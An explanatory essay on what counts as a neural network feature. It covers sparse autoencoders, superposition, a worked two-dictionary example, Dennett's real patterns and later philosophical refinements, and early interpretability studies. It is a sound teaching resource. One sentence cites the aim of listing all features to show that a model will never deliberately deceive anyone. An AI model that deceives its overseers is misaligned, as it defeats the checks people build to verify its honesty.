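# What a neural network feature is: real patterns, deflationary accounts and privileged variables

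## What a feature, a dictionary and a claim about a model's concept are

A feature is a property of the input that a neural network represents in its internal activity, such as a sentence being in French, an image showing a curve or a passage concerning consent. The term belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's outputs by the computations inside it. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the network's numerical weights. Nobody writes the features in by hand, so researchers have to look for them after training. Current methods find millions of candidates. Researchers do not agree on what makes a candidate one of the model's own features, or on whether the phrase "the model's own" refers to anything.

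### Activation vectors, directions and neurons

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. For a token in its context, each layer computes a list of numbers called the activation vector. The vector's length is fixed for a given model. It is 512 numbers in Pythia-70M and 1,024 in Pythia-410M, two small open models that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues studied in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). The numbers are the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions. Much of the research concerns the residual stream, a running total that each layer adds its output to and that later layers take as input.

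A direction is an arrow of length one in this space. The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature corresponds to a direction and that features present together simply add up. An activation vector $x$ is then roughly a weighted sum,

$$x \approx f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + f_3 d_3 + \dots$$

where $d_i$ is the direction for feature $i$ and $f_i$ is how strongly that feature is present. To estimate $f_i$, a researcher takes the dot product of $x$ with $d_i$ (multiply the matching coordinates and add the results). To strengthen the feature, the researcher adds a multiple of $d_i$ to $x$ while the model is running and watches what happens to the output. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings and list a number of representations that do not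 fit it.

The simplest arrangement would be one feature per coordinate, or neuron. In image networks, researchers have found neurons that respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve, but many neurons do not. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that is active for pictures of both cats and cars. This is called polysemanticity, and it makes a neuron a poor unit of explanation, because we can know that the neuron is active without knowing which of several unrelated things is present.

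Part of the trouble may be the choice of coordinates. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, point out that one can apply an invertible linear map to a set of word vectors, apply the inverse map to the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically even though the coordinates have changed. Similarly, nothing in the architecture sets the residual stream's axes apart. Elsewhere in the network, an activation function acts on each coordinate separately. This gives the axes a special role, and Elhage and colleagues call such a coordinate system a privileged basis. The term describes the architecture and does not settle whether a trained model has a privileged set of features, because the features need not line up with the axes even where the axes are special.

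### Superposition

Polysemantic neurons may also have a deeper cause called superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model could plausibly use far more properties than that. Superposition can work because the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$, and because most features are absent from most inputs, so two overlapping features seldom occur together.

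Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in small networks trained on artificial data whose features they had chosen in advance. One of these networks had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

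Superposition causes interference between features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the activation vector's dot products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. Setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths. But if all three features are active at equal strength, their vectors cancel and the activation vector is zero, the same as when none is active, so no method can distinguish the two cases from that vector.

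Superposition in large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons do not establish it, because they can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. Shi and colleagues show that rotating two perpendicular feature directions by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, even though the directions remain perpendicular and no information is lost.

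### How a sparse autoencoder builds a dictionary

The directions are known in the artificial networks, but in a language model a researcher must infer them from activation vectors alone. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rebuilds each activation vector from a few parts. It produces a dictionary, a set of directions whose weighted sums approximate the model's activation vectors. Each entry in the dictionary, with its direction and its activation, is called a latent. Many papers call latents "features", including *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), which then examines how these "features" relate to human concepts. Using separate words for latents and features avoids assuming an answer to that question.

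An SAE has two halves. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, they are

$$f(x) = \sigma(W^{\text{enc}}x + b^{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W^{\text{dec}}f(x) + b^{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder, on the left, takes an activation vector $x$ and computes one number per latent. The function $\sigma$ turns negative values into zeros, and most latents end up at zero. The decoder, on the right, multiplies each latent's direction (a column of $W^{\text{dec}}$) by its activation and adds everything up, giving the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts the weights and the offsets $b$ to make the following quantity small, on average, over activation vectors from a large body of text:

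$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x)\rVert_1$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' activations, multiplied by a coefficient $\lambda$ that sets the strength of the penalty. Counting the active latents would be more direct, but the count changes only in jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Cunningham and colleagues used a loss of this form. Researchers usually also fix each direction's length at one, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions.

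Neither term refers to human concepts or to what the model does next with the vector. A person or another language model labels a latent later, by reading the passages on which it is most active and writing a description.

### One activation vector, two dictionaries

A case small enough to work by hand shows how two dictionaries can disagree. Let dictionary A hold the three directions 120 degrees apart:

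$$a_1=(1,\,0), \quad a_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad a_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Turn the whole arrangement by 60 degrees to get dictionary B:

$$b_1=\left(\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad b_2=\left(\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \quad b_3=(-1,\,0)$$

Now take the activation vector $x = (\tfrac32, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and set the latents' activations by hand, leaving aside how an encoder would find them. Both dictionaries rebuild $x$ exactly:

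$$x = 2a_1 + a_2 = 2b_1 + b_2$$

Both dictionaries give zero error. Each has two active latents whose activations add up to 3, so both have a penalty of $3\lambda$ and the same total SAE loss.

Suppose an investigator labels A's latents "permission", "medicine" and "law". B's directions are sums of A's directions, with $b_1 = a_1 + a_2$, $b_2 = a_1 + a_3$ and $b_3 = a_2 + a_3$, so reasonable labels for B would be "permission in medicine", "permission in law" and "medical law". An investigator using A would report that the passage that produced $x$ is about permission and, less strongly, medicine. An investigator using B would report medical permission with some legal permission mixed in. Only the second report mentions law, and $x$ gives no basis for choosing between them.

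One vector is a weak test. The vector $(1, 0)$ takes one latent in A and two in B, while $(\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ takes two in A and one in B. Over a large body of text, the activation vectors might clearly favour one dictionary. Whether they rule out every rival is a question of identifiability, that is, whether the data and stated assumptions fix a unique answer up to harmless relabelling, such as listing the same latents in another order. Barez and colleagues define the term for SAEs by supposing that some true dictionary generated the activation vectors and asking whether training recovers it. That definition assumes that a true dictionary exists, which is part of what is in dispute.

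### Width, sparsity level and seed

Some of what an SAE finds depends on settings the investigator picks before training, including width, sparsity level and seed. Width is the number of latents. Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, with widths from 768 to 98,304. The sparsity level, written L0, is the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. The investigator controls it through $\lambda$ or, in a common variant, by keeping only the $k$ largest activations; Barez and colleagues give 32 to 150 as the usual range for $k$. The seed is the number used to start the random generator that sets the SAE's initial weights. There is no reason to prefer one seed to another, but Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found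 that changing the seed alone changes which latents appear.

Width and the sparsity penalty also interact. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, needs two active latents to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it needs only one active latent. The penalty therefore favours the nine-latent dictionary, although the six-latent dictionary describes the same objects.

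Feature splitting happens when an investigator trains a wider dictionary and several narrower latents replace one broad latent. Feature absorption happens when a general latent fails to fire on some cases because a more specific latent fires instead. For example, a latent for words beginning with S may stay at zero on "short" while a latent for that word is active.

Training a second SAE with a different width or seed does not change the language model's weights. The latents are not arbitrary merely because an investigator chose the settings. It matters how much of what appears at one setting also appears at others.

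### What it takes for a model to have the concept of consent

A researcher might find a latent that is active on passages about consent and conclude that the model has the concept of consent. This conclusion conflates three claims, about existence, uniqueness and content, and each needs its own evidence.

The existence claim is that something in the model's activity varies with consent and affects what the model does. A researcher can support the first part by predicting from the activation vectors whether a passage involves consent, and the second by changing those vectors and observing the output. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the same steps to refusal, in which a model declines to answer a harmful request. Predicting refusal from a layer's activations shows that refusal is decodable from that layer, and producing refusals by altering those activations shows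 that the intervention has that effect under the conditions tested. They argue that neither result justifies speaking of *the* refusal mechanism.

The word "the" implies uniqueness, which is easy to overlook in "the concept of consent" but clearer in "the model's consent feature". The second phrase implies that exactly one item in the model represents consent, so a sound method should find it again at another dictionary width or with another seed. But a model can have more than one representation of the same concept. Barez and colleagues point out that even when a direction steers a model towards or away from refusal, other structures in the same model may also represent refusal, and researchers may not have found them. In the hand-worked case, "permission" has its own direction in dictionary A but none in dictionary B. Shi and colleagues treat reading a feature's value and identifying its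 direction as different levels of claim, because the first can succeed where the second fails.

The content claim is that the item represents *consent*, rather than the word "consent", agreement in general, or the paperwork that often accompanies them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows a distinction from the philosophy of mind between a vehicle, which is the internal item that takes part in the computation, such as a direction, and its content, which is what that item stands for. Philosophers have competing theories of what makes a vehicle stand for cats and not for dogs or cat-shaped things. Consent is a harder case than cats because someone may sign a form under threat, nod without having understood, or agree without using any of the usual words. A latent could sort everyday passages well and still get all of these cases wrong.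 Even if it got them right, it would remain an open question whether that is what it takes to represent consent.

### Three views of what such a claim is about

Privileged-variable realism holds that one set of variables belongs to the model itself, regardless of an investigator's method or purpose. On this view, if two dictionaries disagree, at least one of them has missed those variables. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) sets out conditions under which there would be only one efficient dictionary.

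Pattern realism holds that features are what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls real patterns, which are regularities that let someone describe data more briefly than by listing it in full. On this view, several incompatible sets of features can be equally real, and which set to use depends on the purpose.

Content deflationism holds that a model's mechanism consists of vectors and the operations on them, while everyday content such as "consent" belongs to the interpreter's explanation. On this view, the label "consent" may help people understand and predict what the model does, but it does not name another part of the computation.

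## Dennett's real patterns and later pattern realism, 1991 to 2007

Pattern realism grew out of a dispute among philosophers of mind about whether beliefs exist or whether brain science would show that they don't. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defended a position in between. He had earlier compared beliefs to centres of gravity, which are mathematical points and not lumps of matter. Some critics objected that centres of gravity are obviously fictions, and others that they are obviously real. Dennett replied that the useful question about an abstract object is whether it is useful in science. His example of a useless one was the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is as well defined as a centre of gravity but explains nothing.

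Attributing beliefs to people is justified mainly by how well it predicts what they do. Anyone can predict that a person will duck when a brick flies at them, but tracing the photons and neurotransmitters involved would be hopeless. In what Dennett calls the intentional stance, we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This works only if there is some order in what people do, and Dennett wanted a test for when such order is really there.

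### A description shorter than the bit map

Dennett starts with six pictures, A to F, each made of ten rows of ninety dots. One program printed them all, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones along each row to make five black squares with gaps between them. He calls this pattern bar code. The program also added random noise, at 25% in A, 10% in B, 25% in C, 1% in D, 33% in E and 50% in F. The squares are almost perfect in D and invisible in F.

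Suppose someone has to send a frame to a person who cannot see it. The sender can always describe it dot by dot, as a bit map, which takes 900 bits. Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which a series is random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series itself. So data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

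That last phrase makes the test objective. Dennett points out that if we rewrote frame B in hexadecimal digits, we could hardly tell it from a random string, although the same pattern would still be there. Creatures with other senses or interests might notice patterns that we miss. But he also holds that a pattern must be something an observer could in principle pick out. The same program printed F, but no trace of bar code survives in the dots, so he does not count the pattern as present there.

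The length of a description has to include the length of the code. The sender can transmit the letter "F" in place of a frame only if the receiver already has a list of names. A general system would need a name for every possible frame of 900 dots, and the names would be as long as the bit maps.

### The compression in numbers

Dennett describes frame D as bar code with a list of exceptions, and does not count the bits. Listing exceptions by position is a poor code for most of his frames. A number between 1 and 900 takes 10 bits, so the nine or so exceptions in D cost about 90 bits, but the 90 or so in B cost 900, and the sender might as well use the bit map. A better code takes advantage of the noise rate $p$. It spends $\log_2(1/p)$ bits on each flipped dot and $\log_2(1/(1-p))$ bits on each of the others, for an average total of

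$$900\left[p\log_2\frac1p+(1-p)\log_2\frac1{1-p}\right].$$

In frame B, a flipped dot takes 3.32 bits to encode and an unflipped one takes 0.152, so the total is $90 \times 3.32 + 810 \times 0.152$, or about 422 bits.

| Frame | Noise | Expected flipped dots | Bits to record them | Saving against the bit map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 73 | 827 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 422 | 478 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 730 | 170 |
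| E | 33% | 297 | 823 | 77 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 900 | 0 |

The saving must also exceed the number of bits needed to state the bar-code rule and the noise rate. If these take 40 bits, the description of frame E is still 37 bits shorter than the bit map, while that of F is 40 bits longer. This agrees with Dennett's remark that such a description of F would tend to be slightly longer than the bit map. If they took 80 bits, E's description would also be longer than the bit map. A frame ten times as large with E's noise rate would save about 770 bits before subtracting the bits for the same rule, so whether a faint pattern allows a shorter description can depend on how much data there is.

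Ordinary compression software also saves less space as a pattern gets noisier. In an illustration by Tyler Millhouse, reproduced on the website Geometry Matters, six checkerboard images of 65 KB each compress to 1, 19, 30, 46, 58 and 65 KB as the noise increases.

### The Game of Life

The frames are static, so Dennett next turns to a world in which patterns support predictions. John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either on or off. A cell's next state depends on how many of its eight neighbours are on. If two are on, the cell stays as it is. If three are on, it will be on, and with any other number it will be off. Anyone who knows the present grid can calculate every later one without error.

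Even so, people who study the game talk about larger objects. A glider is a group of five cells whose shape reappears one step along the diagonal every four ticks. No cell moves, but we naturally say that the glider does. An eater is a configuration that can destroy a glider in four ticks and then repair itself. Predictions about gliders and eaters are quick to make but only usually correct, because stray debris can break either one.

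One can in principle build a universal computer out of such parts. Dennett cites William Poundstone's estimate that a self-reproducing version would take about $10^{13}$ cells, and he imagines a machine on that scale playing chess against itself. An observer who knew it was playing chess could work out a good move and predict the next stream of gliders from that, instead of calculating trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of ticks. The prediction might be wrong, since the program may play badly, but it would take vastly less calculation.

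Nothing in this world is hidden, and the chess description adds nothing to the cells. Dennett still thinks such patterns have effects. He compares a "Free Lunch" sign in a New York restaurant with the same sign in Tokyo. What passers-by take the sign to mean predicts the size of the crowd better than the sign's colour or typeface does, and we can test this by changing the sign. Dennett holds that anyone who finds a predictive pattern of this sort has found a causal power.

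### Two observers who both predict well

Suppose Jones and Brown are betting on the next dot in a series. Jones sees a bar code pattern with a lot of noise, as in frame E. Brown has found a further regularity in what Jones treats as noise, and his complicated rule fails only 5% of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that her simple rule lets her place more bets with less work, and that she would be broke if her pattern were an illusion.

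Recording the exceptions to Jones's rule takes 823 bits, and recording the exceptions to Brown's takes 258. Brown's description of the frame is therefore shorter unless his rule takes over 565 bits more to state than Jones's. Dennett bases the choice on practical considerations rather than total length: how fast and reliably we can spot the simpler pattern, how dangerous mistakes are and how many resources we can devote to calculation. Engineers use Newton's mechanics for much the same reasons, even though they know Einstein's is more accurate.

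In his more radical case, two interpreters, Brown and Jones, each attribute a set of beliefs and desires to a woman named Ella. The two sets mostly agree but sometimes lead to different predictions, even about whether she will kill herself. Each interpreter predicts some of the disputed cases correctly and treats the errors as noise, and neither can find any regularity in the successes that would improve their own account. Dennett concludes that both patterns could be equally real, with no deeper fact about which of them gives Ella's actual beliefs.

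For Dennett, even Ella's death does not settle that question. He grants that the details of her last seconds would favour the interpreter who predicted her death, but they concern how her body carries out the act, and both interpreters had agreed to ignore that level for the sake of practical prediction. An interpretation can still be plainly wrong, and we can reject it if its defender has to invent ever stranger beliefs to rescue it.

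### Dennett among his contemporaries

Dennett places himself on a scale that runs from strong realism about beliefs to the denial that there are any. Jerry Fodor is at the realist end. He holds that beliefs are real only if the pattern we see in behaviour also exists in the brain as a pattern of structures, namely sentences in an inner language of thought. On this view, behaviour is produced the way the six frames were, by a clean process with noise added.

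Dennett answers this with a second set of frames. He scattered black dots most densely around five evenly spaced columns, with no sharp edges. He then repeatedly picked a vertical strip of three dots at random and gave all three the majority colour. Edges gradually appeared, and the result looked much like bar code. A close observer can tell the two processes apart, because the second often puts an edge one dot out of place, but it can still be sensible to describe both results as bar code. A crisp pattern in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that the mechanism behind it is equally crisp.

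Donald Davidson's view is closer to Dennett's. He also allows rival interpretations of one person, but he compares them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the disagreement, because Fahrenheit can be converted to Celsius without loss, while Brown and Jones would bet differently on what Ella does next.

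Richard Rorty, on the other side, holds that the pattern exists only in the eyes of its beholders. Dennett replies that astrologers also see elaborate patterns, but nobody has ever got rich by betting on them. Paul Churchland accepts that belief talk predicts well but expects neuroscience to replace it with something much better. Dennett regards that expectation as a hunch. He grants that a full neural description would predict more, but says it might be so long and laborious to use that it would hardly improve on the bit map. He leaves it to others to say whether his view is a kind of realism.

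### Haugeland on what counts as an element

A bit map is a list of elements, and in *Pattern and Being* (1993) the philosopher John Haugeland asked what makes them count as elements. Streetlight (2016) opened *Reading for Feburary*, an online reading group on the essay, where one participant said that we have to take the dots as given before we can speak of a pattern of dots. The participant added that among blind people a printed dot would not be an element, though a raised one might be.

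The number of bits needed to describe a frame depends on what we choose as its elements. If we treat each ten-by-ten block of dots in a noiseless frame as one element, the frame has nine elements, and the full list takes 9 bits instead of 900. The rule "alternate black and white" then saves almost nothing over the full list, so by Dennett's test the pattern has nearly vanished, although the picture is the same.

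This matters little for the Game of Life, where Conway's rule fixes the cells, but a great deal for Ella. Dennett says the data points in her case are beliefs and the like, not movements or brain cells. Brown and Jones have no list of her beliefs until they have begun to interpret her, so they have no neutral bit map to measure their interpretations against.

Haugeland's own answer is that objects depend on standards. As another member of the group explains it, a thing counts as an object of some kind only within a domain whose rules it could be found to break. In chess, for example, neither the pieces nor the rules come first. An anthropologist could discover that a foreign community plays chess with unfamiliar equipment, and a piece there would be a bishop because of its role under the rules.

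Dennett could reply by always starting from a physical description and measuring how much talk of beliefs shortens it. That makes the baseline less arbitrary, but he must then also count the length of the translation from physics to beliefs. He says himself that an observer of the chess-playing grid needs a scheme for which cells count as which symbols, and with a long enough scheme one could read chess into almost anything. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) uses the length of the translation as its test, so a system has a pattern to a high degree if a short program can compute a faithful interpretation of it. This view is more firmly realist than Dennett's because it can rule out an interpretation for being too contrived.

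### Ladyman and Ross's definition

James Ladyman and Don Ross adopted Dennett's idea of real patterns in *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), a book on the metaphysics of science. According to McAllister's *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?* (2026), they wanted to avoid an explosion in the number of real patterns or making what is real depend on how much noise an observer will tolerate, both of which Dennett seemed to allow. Their definition of a real pattern has three parts.

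The first part is projectibility. A pattern must support calculations about cases nobody has yet observed, as the laws of motion let us compute where a planet will be from where it is now. The second part, efficient encoding, is close to Dennett's test. A model of the pattern must encode information about some data more efficiently than the bit map does. Ladyman and Ross measure this efficiency by logical depth, the number of steps a computer needs to produce a string from its shortest program, rather than by the program's length.

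The third part is non-redundancy. A pattern fails if some physically possible device could compute the same data from another real pattern of lower logical depth. The aim is to keep only the patterns we would need for a complete account of the data. Adding useless detail to a good pattern would then not produce a second real pattern.

Philosophers disagree about how far this limits Dennett's plurality. McAllister thinks it leaves at most one real pattern in any dataset, since the most economical encoding disqualifies the rest. He complains that Ladyman and Ross give no reason to expect so few. Suñé and Martínez, in *Real patterns and indispensability*, think it leaves far too many, because they read the clause as disqualifying a pattern only when a simpler one can compute all the data.

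Their reading fits the wording better. We cannot compute frame A from bar code alone, because bar code does not specify which dots are flipped, so it disqualifies nothing. McAllister's result follows only if each pattern includes its full list of exceptions. Jones and Brown would then both have complete descriptions of the same frame, and only the more economical one would qualify.

Suñé and Martínez support their own complaint with a constructed case. They measure simplicity by program length. They join three random strings of 200 MB each and repeat the result to get 1,200 MB of data. The shortest program for the data is about 600 MB, since it needs one copy of each string and an instruction to repeat them. The first string is a real pattern in the data. They then add 200 MB of random junk to it. The padded string still helps to rebuild the data, because a program can cut off the junk, and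 no pattern that is simple enough to disqualify the padded string contains all of the data. The padded string therefore counts as a real pattern, although half of it is useless.

They propose a different clause, under which a simpler pattern makes another dispensable if adding the other would not further shorten the description of the data. This rules out the padded string, but it gives no basis for choosing between Jones and Brown. Jones's rule is simpler, but it misses regularities that Brown's captures, so neither makes the other dispensable.

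Ladyman and Ross meant their ontology to allow many patterns. It is relative to scale, as Dicken (2008) notes in *Conditions may apply*, a review of their book, and they call the resulting abundance "rainforest realism". McAllister's example of sea level shows how patterns can coexist without competing. The sea surface is about 20 km further from the Earth's centre at the equator than at the poles because the Earth rotates. It is also about 150 m higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because of uneven gravity, and about 0.2 m higher at the Pacific end of the Panama Canal than at the Atlantic end. An oceanographer needs all three patterns to account for the measurements. Brown and Jones's disagreement about what Ella will do is a different kind of plurality, which non-redundancy does not directly support.

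McAllister argues that all patterns are real. Any string of the right length is a pattern in the data if we add a suitable remainder, and he reasons that because the world caused the whole dataset, something in the world must have caused each part. He rejects compression as a test because changing the background noise can change which pattern compresses the data best, even when the cause of interest stays the same. This objection is serious for anyone who wants to use compression to find causes, but less so for Dennett, who asks whether a pattern is present in these data and accepts that frame F has lost its bar code.

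### Whether two good compressions show that neither is privileged

A description of the data can be the right one even if another also compresses the data well. In frame B, an observer who notices bar code only in the top five rows can record those rows in about 211 bits and send the other 450 dots one by one, for a total of about 661 bits, well below the length of the bit map. An observer who sees bar code everywhere needs 422. Both have found a real pattern in Dennett's sense, but the first has missed half of it. Dennett's test is a threshold, so many descriptions can pass it even when one is clearly the best.

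Ella's case is harder because Dennett stipulates that neither interpreter can improve. Suppose two rules each make 900 yes-or-no predictions. They agree on 720 and are right on 90% of those. On the other 180, each rule is right half the time, in no discernible order. Each rule therefore makes 162 mistakes, a rate of 18%, and recording them takes about 612 bits.

A third observer could use both rules, expecting 10% errors where they agree and treating the rest as coin tosses. That takes about 338 bits where the rules agree and 180 where they differ, or 518 in total. This saves 94 bits, so the combined description is shorter than either rival if the second rule takes fewer than 94 bits to state. With ten times as many predictions, the saving grows to about 944 bits, while the second rule takes no more bits to state than before. Two rivals of this kind can therefore both be real, but given enough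 data they cannot both be the best compression, because combining them gives a better one.

This only partly helps someone who thinks that one interpretation must be right. The combined description gives even odds on the questions that divide Brown and Jones, so it supports neither of them and does not tell an interpreter what Ella believed in those cases. It is also more work to use than either rule. Dennett could still be right that nothing deeper settles the dispute, but his picture of two equally good accounts fails as a claim about long-run compression.

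For a fixed programming language, a best description exists because program lengths are whole numbers and one of them must be the smallest, but two different programs could tie for it. Changing the language can change the lengths by a constant. Suñé and Martínez point out that this constant does not depend on the data, so it is unimportant for very large datasets, but it could easily matter for a frame like E, where the whole saving is 77 bits. No general procedure can compute the length of the shortest program for every string. A realist can nearly always say that the best description has yet to be found. This will often be impossible to refute, but it is not evidence that the description would be unique.

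The prospects are better for modeling the process that produces the data than for modeling one particular record. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, which comments on Dennett's paper, describes a technique for building a minimal model that predicts as well as any pattern in the signal can. Nobody had proved that model unique when the review appeared, and the reviewer joked that this "saved for another day" the philosopher Quine, who argued that rival translations can be equally correct.

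Even a unique shortest description might not pick out a unique set of patterns. Suñé and Martínez note that the shortest description accounts for all of the data at once, while the patterns scientists study are mostly partial. For example, geneticists learn a good deal from stretches of DNA rich in one pair of bases, although nobody could rebuild a genome from them. We would still need a principled way to divide the whole description into parts. Wallace (2024) finds in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* that real patterns explain only part of how physical descriptions in terms of particles relate to those in terms of continuous matter, and looks to shared mathematical structure to explain the rest.

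Two good compressions of the same data are enough to support Dennett's modest claim that both patterns are real, but they don't show that neither is privileged. To show that, a pluralist needs rival descriptions that remain after every improvement, including combining them. Someone who believes in privileged variables needs conditions under which the best description is unique and divides into parts in only one way. Later attempts to apply description length to dictionaries would have to provide the same conditions.

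## The search for a model's true features, 2020 to 2024

The researchers who first looked for features inside neural networks started from individual neurons that seemed to respond to recognisable things. They had no proof that the best description of a network is unique. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) drew three general claims from this work: features are the fundamental unit of neural networks and correspond to directions; weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can read as algorithms; and similar features and circuits form in different models.

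Olah and colleagues called their claims speculative and compared them to three that the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues meant their own claims both as facts about networks and as advice on how to study them. The advice could be good even if some other way of dividing up a network worked equally well. The factual claim is stronger because a fundamental unit is supposed to be what the network is made of.

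### Curve detectors and mixed neurons

Their most careful study was of a family of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Each neuron responds to curves at one orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels. When the researchers generated images to excite such a neuron as much as possible, they got curves. When they rotated a picture of a curve, one neuron responded less and the neuron for the next orientation responded more. They also examined the weights leading into these neurons and found in them a procedure for detecting curves. They then set the weights of replacement neurons by hand to carry out that procedure, and the replacements behaved much like the originals.

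This is good evidence that InceptionV1 detects curves and that we know how. It is much weaker evidence about what the whole network is made of, because the network also has polysemantic neurons, such as one that responds to both cats and cars. Another neuron detects cars fairly cleanly, but in the next layer the network spreads car detection over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues hoped to "unfold" such a network into pure features, which assumes that there are pure features behind the mixed neurons.

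"Zoom In" acknowledged that its evidence for the third claim, that similar features form in different networks, was anecdotal. Its researchers had seen curve detectors in several image networks, including AlexNet and VGG19. If features in general recurred across networks, researchers could draw up a periodic table of visual features. If most did not, they would have to study a few important models one by one.

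### Three definitions of a feature

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions of a feature. The first, any function of the input, was too broad, because they thought "cat" and "car" were features in a way that "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" were not. The second, any property humans can understand, would exclude a chemical structure that no chemist has noticed yet, even though AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, might rely on it. The third, which they had in mind for the rest of the paper, was a property of the input that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to. They called this definition slightly circular and did not insist on it.

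In the cat and car example, let $c$ be 1 if a picture contains a cat and $k$ be 1 if it contains a car, and let each be 0 otherwise. The sum $s = c + k$ and the difference $d = c - k$ carry the same information as $c$ and $k$, since $c = (s+d)/2$ and $k = (s-d)/2$. A definition that counts $c$ and $k$ as features, but not $s$ and $d$, must therefore rely on something other than the information they carry.

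Sparsity is one candidate criterion for choosing between the pairs. Suppose 5% of pictures contain only a cat, 5% only a car and 1% both. The first pair has an average of 0.12 nonzero numbers per picture and the second has 0.21, because a lone cat or car makes both $s$ and $d$ nonzero. But if 20% of pictures contained both, the averages would be 0.50 and 0.40, and the mixtures would be sparser. Sparsity can therefore select a pair of variables, but the choice depends on the pictures.

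The third definition avoids this by appealing to a larger network, but it leaves the required size unspecified. A network large enough to have a neuron for dogs might have neurons only for breeds if it were made larger. The definition picks out a fixed set of features only if all networks beyond some size have neurons for the same features, and nobody had shown that they do.

In their work on superposition, Elhage and colleagues suggested that a trained network may be a noisy simulation of a much larger one in which each feature has its own neuron and features do not interfere with one another. If so, there is a fact about which features the small network has. They are the neurons of the larger network, and recovering them is a technical problem.

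Elhage and colleagues wanted to list a model's features for a practical reason. To show that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, a researcher would like to make a statement about *all* of its features, which requires a way to list them. They counted any method that provides such a list as a solution to superposition.

### A dictionary for 512 neurons

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic then tried to make the list for a very small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). The model had one attention block, which moves information between tokens, followed by one MLP block, a layer of 512 neurons that processes each token separately. The researchers trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of the MLP's activation vectors, and looked most closely at one with 4,096 latents.

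They took no side on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". But they said that finding similar features in different models suggested that features exist beyond any one model.

They also tried a test close to Dennett's, looking for the dictionary that gave the shortest description, measured as the total information in the SAE and the data together. In this first large demonstration, a lower total did not generally go with sparser or more understandable latents. Dictionaries with hundreds of latents active at once could have a lower total than sparser ones because they rebuilt the activation vectors more accurately. The group relied instead on several checks, including reading the passages that activated each latent and judging whether they made sense.

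Many individual latents were still impressive. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activated one latent, and 98% of those that activated it strongly. No single neuron was equivalent to this latent. Removing the latent's contribution made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. When the researchers gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value, the model produced Arabic script.

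### One base64 latent becomes three

Base64 encodes computer data as long strings of letters, digits and a couple of symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for such strings, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. This is an example of feature splitting, and Bricken and colleagues worked out what the three latents did.

One of the three latents was active mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. Both raised the probability of typical base64 tokens, but the digit latent raised the probability of another digit much less. This is because the tokenizer normally merges two digits in a row into one token, so a single-digit token is unlikely to be followed by another digit. The third latent seemed to follow no rule at first, but it responded to strings that decode into ordinary text. One clue was a token that decodes to six spaces in a row.

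Nobody was looking for these distinctions. The difference between digits and letters affects what should come next, so it is useful to the model, and it would be odd to say the interpreter invented it. But the broad latent in the smaller dictionary also responded to something real and predicted the right kind of token. The discovery doesn't refute either description, as a pattern realist would expect.

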